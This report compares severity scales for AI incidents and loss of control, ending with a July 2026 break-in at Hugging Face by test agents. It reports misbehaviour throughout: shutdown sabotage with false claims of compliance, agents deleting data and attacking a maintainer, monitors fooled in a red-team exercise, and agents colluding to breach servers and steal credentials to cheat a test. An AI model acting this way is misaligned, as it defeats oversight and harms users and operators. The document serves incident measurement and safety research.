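### The kinds of harm and their anchors

Most of the list comes from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed after its staff had annotated about 100 AI incidents. The framework separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which usually has to be inferred. The annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's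 automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it is debatable whether this harmed anyone.

Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work. Simon Mylius, who built the tracker's classification tool, used a five-level scale for ten kinds of harm. Five of these harms are tangible: physical harm to people, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure, or the environment. The other five are toxic content, differential treatment of groups, and harm to privacy, democratic norms, and human and civil rights. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

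The table gives the anchors for four of the original ten kinds. They come from a version that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adapted for a survey of experts.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or minor irregularities |
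| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
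| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If each kind of harm gets a separate rating, raters don't have to decide how many privacy breaches equal a death. But the public would probably want a single number, and the simplest way to get one is to take the highest rating, as INES does. That only works if a 4 for one kind of harm is about as bad as a 4 for another. Mylius (2025) writes of the scale in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories".

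Deaths and financial losses rated at the same level can differ widely in severity. Level 3 starts at one death or $1 million, and Level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both equate a death with $1 million. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates a death with only $100,000. Wheatley and colleagues valued a death at $6 million in their study of nuclear accidents. At that value, a million deaths would be worth $6 trillion, 60 times the financial loss that counts as catastrophic.

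Comparisons with intangible harms are even harder. Election interference is rated "minor", the same as a broken leg, and an authoritarian takeover is rated Level 4, the same as a loss of $100 million. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The levels also rise unevenly within some kinds of harm. In the draft that Saeri and colleagues first tested, the thresholds for financial loss were $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion. Each was 100 times the one before, so from Level 2 up the level followed a simple formula:

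Level = log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ 2, rounded down

A loss of $5 million, for example, gives 6.7 ÷ 2 = 3.35, which is Level 3. This is a true logarithmic scale, like earthquake magnitude. But in the pilot test, $10 billion proved too low a threshold for a catastrophe, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for Level 5 to $100 billion but left the top of Level 4 at $10 billion. They acknowledge that a loss of $50 billion now fits neither level.

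For physical harm, the threshold rises 100-fold from Level 3 to Level 4 and 10,000-fold from Level 4 to Level 5. An algorithmic system was implicated in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The crashes would get the same rating as an event that killed 900,000.

### Rating two recorded incidents

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Hoffmann and Frase count this as an AI harm because the car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim too late. One death makes the physical harm Level 3. The damage to the car would be Level 1 or 2, depending on whether it exceeded $10,000. The other kinds of harm would probably all be Level 1. These ratings are easy to assign, but the physical harm would still be Level 3 if the car had killed 50 people.

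A case from the Netherlands is much harder to rate. The tax authority used a model to detect welfare fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. It stopped their payments, which put thousands of households into debt. The model treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so a disproportionate share of the accused were immigrants.

The financial loss is probably at least Level 3, since 5,000 households losing $1,000 each would lose $5 million in total. For differential treatment, Level 2 is "clear to systemic discrimination" and Level 3 is "widespread to institutionalized discrimination", and both seem to fit. For human rights, Level 2 means "significant to severe restrictions" and Level 3 means "major to widespread rights violations", each affecting thousands of people. Two careful raters could easily disagree about whether these families' treatment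 was severe or major.

### How a language model assigns the ratings

The tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit incident reports. By 2026 the tracker had classified 1,600 cases, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Few organisations could afford to have experts read and rate that many.

The original version of the tool sent two requests to a Claude model for each incident. The first was to summarise the reports, list the harms they described and classify the type of risk, and the second was to rate the severity of those harms. The second request left out the reports, because Mylius had found that the commentary in them led to mistakes. The tool also saves a short justification for every decision so that people can trace errors.

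Early spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating was one or two levels away from a human's in about 20 per cent of incidents. For physical harm, two levels on the five-level scale can be the difference between no deaths and hundreds. Disagreements were more common for kinds of harm defined in words than for those defined by numbers.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, which statisticians conventionally call "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

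The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus rating for each incident. The researchers compared ratings from eight language models with this consensus, and several models' ratings matched it at least as closely as the reviewers' initial ratings had matched each other.

The tracker's website therefore says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is a low standard if the experts agree only fairly well. The consensus was probably also easier to match than one reviewer's first attempt, because discussion had removed some of the mistakes. However, the score of 0.31 may understate the reviewers' agreement. Most incidents do only a few kinds of harm, so many of the 100 ratings were probably "negligible", and agreement on the most common answer raises this kind of score very little. Ten incidents are too few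 to settle these questions.

When asked to repeat a classification, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69 per cent, averaged over severity and four other classifications. Yet Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the human score on severity.

An advantage of automated rating over INES and the aviation schemes is that the MIT team can rate the whole database again when the criteria or the model change, which it plans to do. Old and new incidents then have ratings from the same model under the same criteria, which makes trends easier to interpret.

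### What the ratings show so far

The published trends come mostly from the older version with ten kinds of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the number of incidents rated moderate or high for several kinds of harm rose every year from 2012 and almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. Incidents involving toxic or malicious content also became more severe over seven years, with fewer rated negligible each year.

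These figures describe reported incidents better than they describe all incidents. Reporting is voluntary, and the MIT team itself calls the trends indicative. Hoffmann and Frase noted in 2023 that more than 99 per cent of the reports in the database were in English, and that it probably overrepresented harms that make news.

The tracker also misses harm that builds up gradually, such as job losses from automation and the effects of data centres' electricity use, because it rates individual incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident was rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed were far more worried about the environment. Even assuming reasonable precautions, they gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing catastrophic environmental harm within five years.

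### Using the anchors to forecast

Saeri and colleagues used the anchors to rate harm that had not happened yet. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds in late 2025.

The experts rated 24 risks from AI, each rating only those in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how much harm they expected by 2030. For example, an expert could put 40 points on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic". This expresses uncertainty better than choosing a single level.

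On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new precautions. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest chance, at 21.5 per cent, which fell to 12 per cent in a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as Level 5. For physical harm it starts above one million deaths, but a loss of $100 billion also qualifies, so an expert thinking about money would have used a much lower threshold. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the anchors could move some risks across the 10 per cent line. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but with stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Some of the gap may also come from who was asked, because the experts in the Delphi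 study specialise in AI risk, and such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do.

### Comparing harms by rank alone

The study also reports an average severity for each risk, which requires arithmetic on ordinal levels. The table compares the five highest averages with the chance of a catastrophe for the same risks, assuming no new precautions.

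| Risk | Average level | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The five risks have almost the same average, but the chance of a catastrophe is much higher for dangerous capabilities than for false information. The averages don't reflect this difference because averaging counts the step from Level 4 to Level 5 the same as the step from Level 1 to Level 2.

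Analysts can avoid the problem by using only the order of the levels, for example by comparing the share of incidents at or above each level. Suppose that ten privacy incidents are all Level 3, while five incidents of physical harm are Level 3 and five are Level 4. The share for physical harm is at least as high at every level and higher at Level 4. Physical harm therefore has the worse record within this scale under any numbering that gives higher levels higher numbers.

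The order of the levels often doesn't settle the question. If eight financial incidents are Level 2 and two are Level 5, a larger share of the privacy incidents is at Level 3 or above, but a larger share of the financial incidents is at Level 4 or above. Someone then has to decide how much worse a catastrophe is than a substantial harm.

Another method, which always gives an answer, is to sort all the incidents from mildest to most severe, with ties sharing a position, and compare the average position of each kind of harm. Analysts can also use the positions to draw a Lorenz curve, a graph economists use to show how much of a country's income goes to the richest people. Here it would show whether a few incidents account for most of the severity, without anyone having to put a price on a death or a privacy breach.

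However, rank methods ignore how much worse one incident is than another. If the worst incident killed two million people, it would be one place above the next whether that one killed a thousand or a million. An incident's position also changes when other incidents enter the database, so adding a thousand trivial cases would push every serious one further up. Rank methods are therefore useful for comparing kinds of harm within one database, but they can't give an incident a lasting rating that people in different countries could quote. And if the levels for different kinds of harm aren't equivalent, the rankings will have the same flaw.

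### Escapes that do no damage

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, reaches the open internet and is caught before it does anything else. The tracker would rate the escape 1, or "negligible", for all 13 kinds of harm, because that rating includes incidents with no reported harm. The football camera that followed the referee's head would probably get the same ratings. The database might not include the escape at all, because it relies on public reports and, according to Hoffmann and Frase, probably underrepresents incidents that happen before a system's release.

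The problem also affects ordinary near misses. Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that runs a red light because the sun confuses its AI. If the car hits a pedestrian, harm has occurred. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, the event is a near miss. If the junction is empty, harm was possible but not imminent. CSET's framework distinguishes the three cases, but a scale of actual harm gives the near miss and the empty junction the same lowest rating.

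An earlier CSET classification instead included near misses in its severity ratings. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* defines harm as "severe" if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a pedestrian who jumped aside would get the same rating as one who died. To distinguish such cases, annotators also recorded whether harm had actually occurred. They found harm in 41 of 100 incidents and a near miss in 15, and could not tell in the other 44.

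An escaped agent could get a high rating on this older scale only if raters decided that it had almost caused serious harm. They can judge this for the car because they can see the pedestrian, but when an agent reaches a server and stops, nobody may know what it would have done next. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) encountered this gap between actual and potential harm in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, when they rated an exposed database 2 to 3 for actual harm, although someone exploiting it could have caused harm at Level 4 or 5.

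Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a way to estimate harm that has not happened. Assessors trace the paths by which an AI system's abilities could lead to harm in society, then estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. The method comes from the aerospace and nuclear industries, where engineers can divide a system into parts and combine the parts' failure rates. Modern AI models can't easily be divided in this way, and they may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise figures.

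For the escaped agent, assessors might put the chance of a deadly attack between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the number of deaths between 100 and 1,000. The expected number of deaths would then be between 0.1 and 10. This range would distinguish the escape from the football camera, but its upper end is 100 times its lower end, which makes it as wide as one level on the scale for financial loss.

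## Scales for loss of control over AI

Several organisations have drawn up scales for loss of control itself, so that an AI's escape can be rated even if it does no damage. The scales differ in whether they measure the danger of the general situation, the disaster that an escape could lead to, or the agent's own conduct.

They also mean different things by "loss of control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared two definitions that came out of large international consultations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this could include a model that cheats on a test, and a scale based on it would have thousands of events to rate. The International AI Safety Report requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control with "no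 clear path to regaining control". Probably no AI product has ever done this, so a scale based on the report's definition would have no events to rate.

### Warning levels for the general situation

In February 2026, the think tank IST published a set of levels that cover both loss of control and the approach to it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse the results. To judge how close that state is, they borrowed a method from intelligence agencies. Analysts first list behaviours that would in theory signal danger, called indicators, and then look for documented cases of each, called indications.

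There are seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing goals that the operators do not share while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs, whether by misstatement or by omission.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
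- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, data or human help beyond what the operators allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, after seeming to have the right one in training.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually becoming less faithful to the operators' intentions over repeated deployments.

Not all of these are sinister. In the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, an agent learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right.

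Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found documented cases of all seven, and proposed six levels for the overall risk.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | No indications anywhere, including in research |
| 1 Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; and/or behaviour in real use that remains sporadic |
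| 3 High | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 Severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
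| 5 Emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm on a large scale; and/or a system that has successfully pursued misaligned goals by itself, with cascading effects on connected systems or critical infrastructure |

Because "and/or" joins the criteria within a level, the same evidence can fit several levels. In one experiment, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let researchers shut them down during a task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Some models also claimed to have complied while describing what they had done to prevent the shutdown.

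This happened only in a controlled test, so it belongs at Level 1. If another laboratory finds the same behaviour, there will be several research findings pointing to one indicator, which meets a criterion for Level 2. But resisting shutdown and misreporting it are two indicators in the same context, which meets a criterion for Level 3.

Level 4 is also ambiguous because semicolons separate its first four criteria, leaving it unclear whether a case must meet all of them or only one. If one is enough, a single coding agent that deletes a customer's files would put the whole world at "severe", because it has done measurable harm. If all four are required, a widespread, well-hidden problem would stay below Level 4 until it caused measurable harm.

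These overlaps matter less for the levels' intended purpose, which is to help companies and governments agree in advance on how to respond as the danger grows. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues modelled the levels on warning systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases. Officials who set a terrorism threat level also weigh mixed evidence and use judgement, and nobody expects two of them to reach the same answer independently.

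The levels work less well for rating a single event, although IST used them this way for three incidents from the summer of 2026, all placed at Level 2. Whether an incident is "isolated" depends on what else has happened, whereas an earthquake's magnitude does not depend on other earthquakes. Two identical escapes a few months apart could be rated Level 2 and then Level 3, because the second would be part of a pattern.

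The criteria also give no time period, so it is hard to know when the level should go down. Level 0 seems out of reach because it requires that researchers have seen no indications, and they have already published many. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level in February 2026, but they warned that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI can act faster than people can respond.

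### A logarithmic score for hypothetical disasters

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked what kind of disaster people have in mind when they talk about loss of control, rather than looking for early signs of it.

A review of 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate their cost. Four of these ended in human extinction. The others involved engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cyber attack, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

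Two qualities seemed to distinguish the scenarios. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, which includes both stopping the AI system and stopping whatever it has set in motion. Stix and colleagues compare this to interrupting a row of falling dominoes, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. They used the two qualities to define three degrees:

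- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people eventually manage it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

To place scenarios on a graph, they converted the economic cost of each one into a score from 0 to 100:

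Score = 100 × log₁₀ D ÷ log₁₀ (5.5 × 10¹⁴)

D is the cost in dollars. A cost of $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. The logarithm of 5.5 × 10¹⁴ is 14.74, so the formula simplifies to about 6.8 × log₁₀ D. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points, and each doubling adds about 2.

| Cost | Score | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 41 | |
| $1.4 billion | 62 | Boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control |
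| $30 billion | 71 | The least costly of the 12 scenarios |
| $624 billion | 80 | A value marked on the graph's axes |
| $555 trillion | 100 | Human extinction |

For example, the logarithm of 1.4 billion is 9.146, and 9.146 × 6.784 = 62.

Of the published scales for loss of control, this appears to be the closest to Richter's formula. A loss of $1 replaces Richter's standard earthquake, and because the logarithm of 1 is zero, there is no reference term to subtract. Each step up the scale multiplies the loss by the same factor, unlike the steps between IST's levels. Two people who agree on the cost will get the same score without further judgement.

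Unlike Richter, who had recordings of real earthquakes, Stix and colleagues applied the formula to 12 fictional scenarios. For six of them, they found an existing cost estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the rest they made a rough calculation of their own.

Logarithms make the scores less sensitive to bad estimates. The $550 trillion figure for extinction comes to only about $70,000 for each person alive. The total would be about $48 quadrillion, nearly 90 times as much, at the $6 million per death that Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents, but the score would rise only from 100 to 113. But logarithms also make large differences look small. A disaster that costs $1 trillion scores only 7 points higher than one that costs $100 billion.

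A more serious weakness is that the graph has only one independent axis. Stix and colleagues could not find separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both qualities. They argue that disasters which take longer to stop usually cost more, and cite research on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. This is reasonable for the 12 scenarios, but the score cannot separately measure persistence, the quality most closely related to control.

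Suppose one agent destroys $2 billion worth of data in a minute and then stops. Another copies itself onto servers around the world and has done no damage so far, but finding the copies costs $1 million. The first scores 63 on both axes, which makes it a bounded loss of control. The second scores 41 and counts as a deviation, even though people are still struggling to stop it.

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which set the losses at which an event becomes a national concern. The threshold was $1 billion for a cyber attack on data, or about $1.4 billion after inflation, and $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyber attacks on physical infrastructure. Using the $100 million threshold, also adjusted for inflation, would lower the boundary from 62 to 55. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries are exact.

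For comparison, the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and would score 64. An AI agent that caused as much damage on its own would only just qualify. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues knew of no real AI event that had qualified. Their examples of deviations were a coding agent that deleted a company's database despite instructions to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something without asking.

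The paper leaves deviations out of the rest of its analysis to discourage false alarms, but acknowledges that some could be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. The score is little help in finding these, because an escape that causes no harm has no score, just as Forsmark has no magnitude on Smythe's nuclear scale.

### Scoring an agent's conduct

A rating that does not depend on cost has to be based on what the agent did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, takes this approach in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention and scored each one on two axes.

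One axis is overreach, or how far the agent knowingly went beyond the task's intended scope. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples such as breaking out of a sandbox, getting around safeguards or using resources the agent was not meant to have. The other axis is deception, which covers steps to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to users or discouraging them from looking into a false statement.

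Separate scores for overreach and deception are useful because either can occur without the other. An agent can break out of a sandbox and openly report it, or stay inside the sandbox and invent its results. Combining the scores would require deciding how large an escape is as bad as a given lie.

Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of the task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. The European aviation scheme similarly rates an event by the safeguards in place against it.

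Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. The overreach score depends on how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and the deception score depends on how hard the deception would have been to detect reliably.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

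The lack of recorded incidents at the top of the scale is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that erased the evidence would be the hardest to find. METR relied mostly on public reports and says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. The most capable models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors could read something similar to those notes. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to do what its researcher did.

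That was in the first half of 2026, and this protection may be weakening. In the safety report released with GPT-6 Astra (its system card), OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Less readable reasoning would also make METR's scores less reliable, because they depend on whether an agent knew it was overstepping its limits.

METR's 44 incidents are notable cases, not a representative sample. Eighteen came from its own tests, which METR chose as the most interesting after finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes rather than how its models behave, so incident counts are not a sound basis for comparing companies.

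METR gives the scores one useful anchor by marking the incidents that came close to what an agent would need to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, METR found that agents inside these companies plausibly could have started one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. This anchor shows how close an incident came to a specific danger, whether or not it did any damage.

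OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 classifies misaligned actions using the severity tiers that OpenAI has for its staff's coding agents. NeuralTrust, a security company, quotes the definition of severity 3 as actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. In simulations based on OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took more of these actions than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI described the rates as low. The definition covers actions that cause no loss, and most people could apply it. But it puts deleting data and disabling a monitor in the same tier, even though a disabled monitor makes every later failure harder to catch.

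A company can also take months to notice an incident that it rates as severe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI flagged two incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring to outside customers whenever the model uses tools. It will probably find more incidents as a result, even if its models behave no worse.

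### Counting incidents in everyday use

Companies and evaluators see only part of what AI agents do. The Loss of Control Observatory looks for incidents among ordinary users. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the observatory's method, which relies on X users posting screenshots of their conversations with AI systems.

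The procedure has four steps:

1. Search X for posts that mention AI alongside a word for scheming or an expression of shock, and that include an image or a link to a conversation. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. Use a cheap language model to discard posts that are clearly irrelevant, such as marketing and jokes. This left 183,420.
3. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and its screenshots and give it a score out of 9. Keep those that score at least 5, of which there were 895.
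4. Merge posts about the same event and remove experiments. This left 698 incidents.

Scheming here means the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour that is either misaligned or covert but not both, such as openly ignoring an instruction to stop.

A post scores 5 if it gives clear evidence of such behaviour and an ordinary error is a less plausible explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or its credibility is in doubt. The score therefore combines how serious the behaviour was with how good the evidence is. A minor act documented by a complete transcript and a worrying one shown only in a cropped screenshot could both score 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended the scores to help decide which cases to investigate first, and warn against using them as an absolute measure of severity.

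| Score | Incidents | Incidents at this score or above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 698 |
| 6 | 152 | 182 |
| 7 | 29 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

The only score of 8 went to an agent that had proposed a change to a widely used software library. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking them. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this.

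The totals in this table fall by a factor of 3.8, then 6.1, then 30. Because the rate is not steady, nobody could use them to estimate how often a 9 will occur, as seismologists do for large earthquakes. Part of the steep drop at the top may come from the model's instructions, which were to choose the lower score when in doubt and to give a 7 or more only if a sceptical safety researcher would find the incident noteworthy.

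The scores are at least fairly consistent. Two human reviewers who rated 52 posts had an agreement score of 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus. The reviewers in the MIT tracker's test scored only 0.31 on a similar measure. However, the 52 posts mixed examples the researchers had picked out as scheming-related with posts they considered irrelevant, and reviewers can agree on such a mixture more easily than on borderline cases.

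The model scored harm separately. Most of the harm was minor or easy to undo, because the agents worked mainly with code and data that had backups. In one of the exceptions, an agent deleted a live system holding two and a half years of student records.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether this was because people were talking about AI more. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and the number of negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so growing attention alone does not seem to explain the increase. But people may have started using agents more, or become better at documenting what went wrong, and neither would mean that a given model had become more likely to misbehave.

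The later figures are harder to interpret. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the observatory's count for July 2026 at over 300, nearly double that for June. The rise caused widespread alarm, coming in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. But the study had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March. If the observatory used the same method throughout, the number must have fallen in the spring and then recovered, rather than climbed steadily. Eastern Eye (2026) gave a total of more than 1,600 for the year so far.

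None of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe comes close to the $1.4 billion boundary, so none would count as loss of control under the definition that Stix and colleagues at Apollo use. Newspapers that report 1,600 "loss-of-control incidents" mean something very different by the term than researchers who warn that loss of control could end in extinction.

Because the data come from posts on X, they include an incident only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it. Most of those who did so in 2026 were software developers, according to Eastern Eye, so the count probably misses many incidents in offices, hospitals and government departments. The observatory thinks its figures are too low. People can also fake screenshots, and although the model checks for signs of this, Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some incidents may not be genuine.

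Posts on X do have the advantage of appearing within minutes, while news reports can take weeks to reach an incident database and tend to cover incidents with a victim. That speed might matter if an emergency team had to shut something down.

The method relies on users' posts, so it works worst for the behaviour it was designed to find. Users can notice when an agent deletes the wrong files or tells a clumsy lie, but they have nothing to post if it successfully conceals what it is doing. As models get better at concealment, the number of recorded incidents could fall even though the danger is growing.

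## One incident on many scales: the break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote to one another throughout the attack, so investigators could read their messages instead of piecing the attack together from screenshots. OpenAI, Hugging Face and staff from METR have published accounts of it. Raters can therefore agree on most of the facts, and any differences between their ratings come mainly from the scales.

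### What happened

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards on its public products. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of what followed.

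Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them used the board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July, and found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board around that time, over 90 per cent quickly joined. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

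The agents broke in to cheat on the test. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that they wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many agents could already work out their flag by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

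Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That is about 160 an hour for four and a half days. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline also told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a mode that only simulates the result.

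According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform. The company said the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that the agents also used four accounts on four other services.

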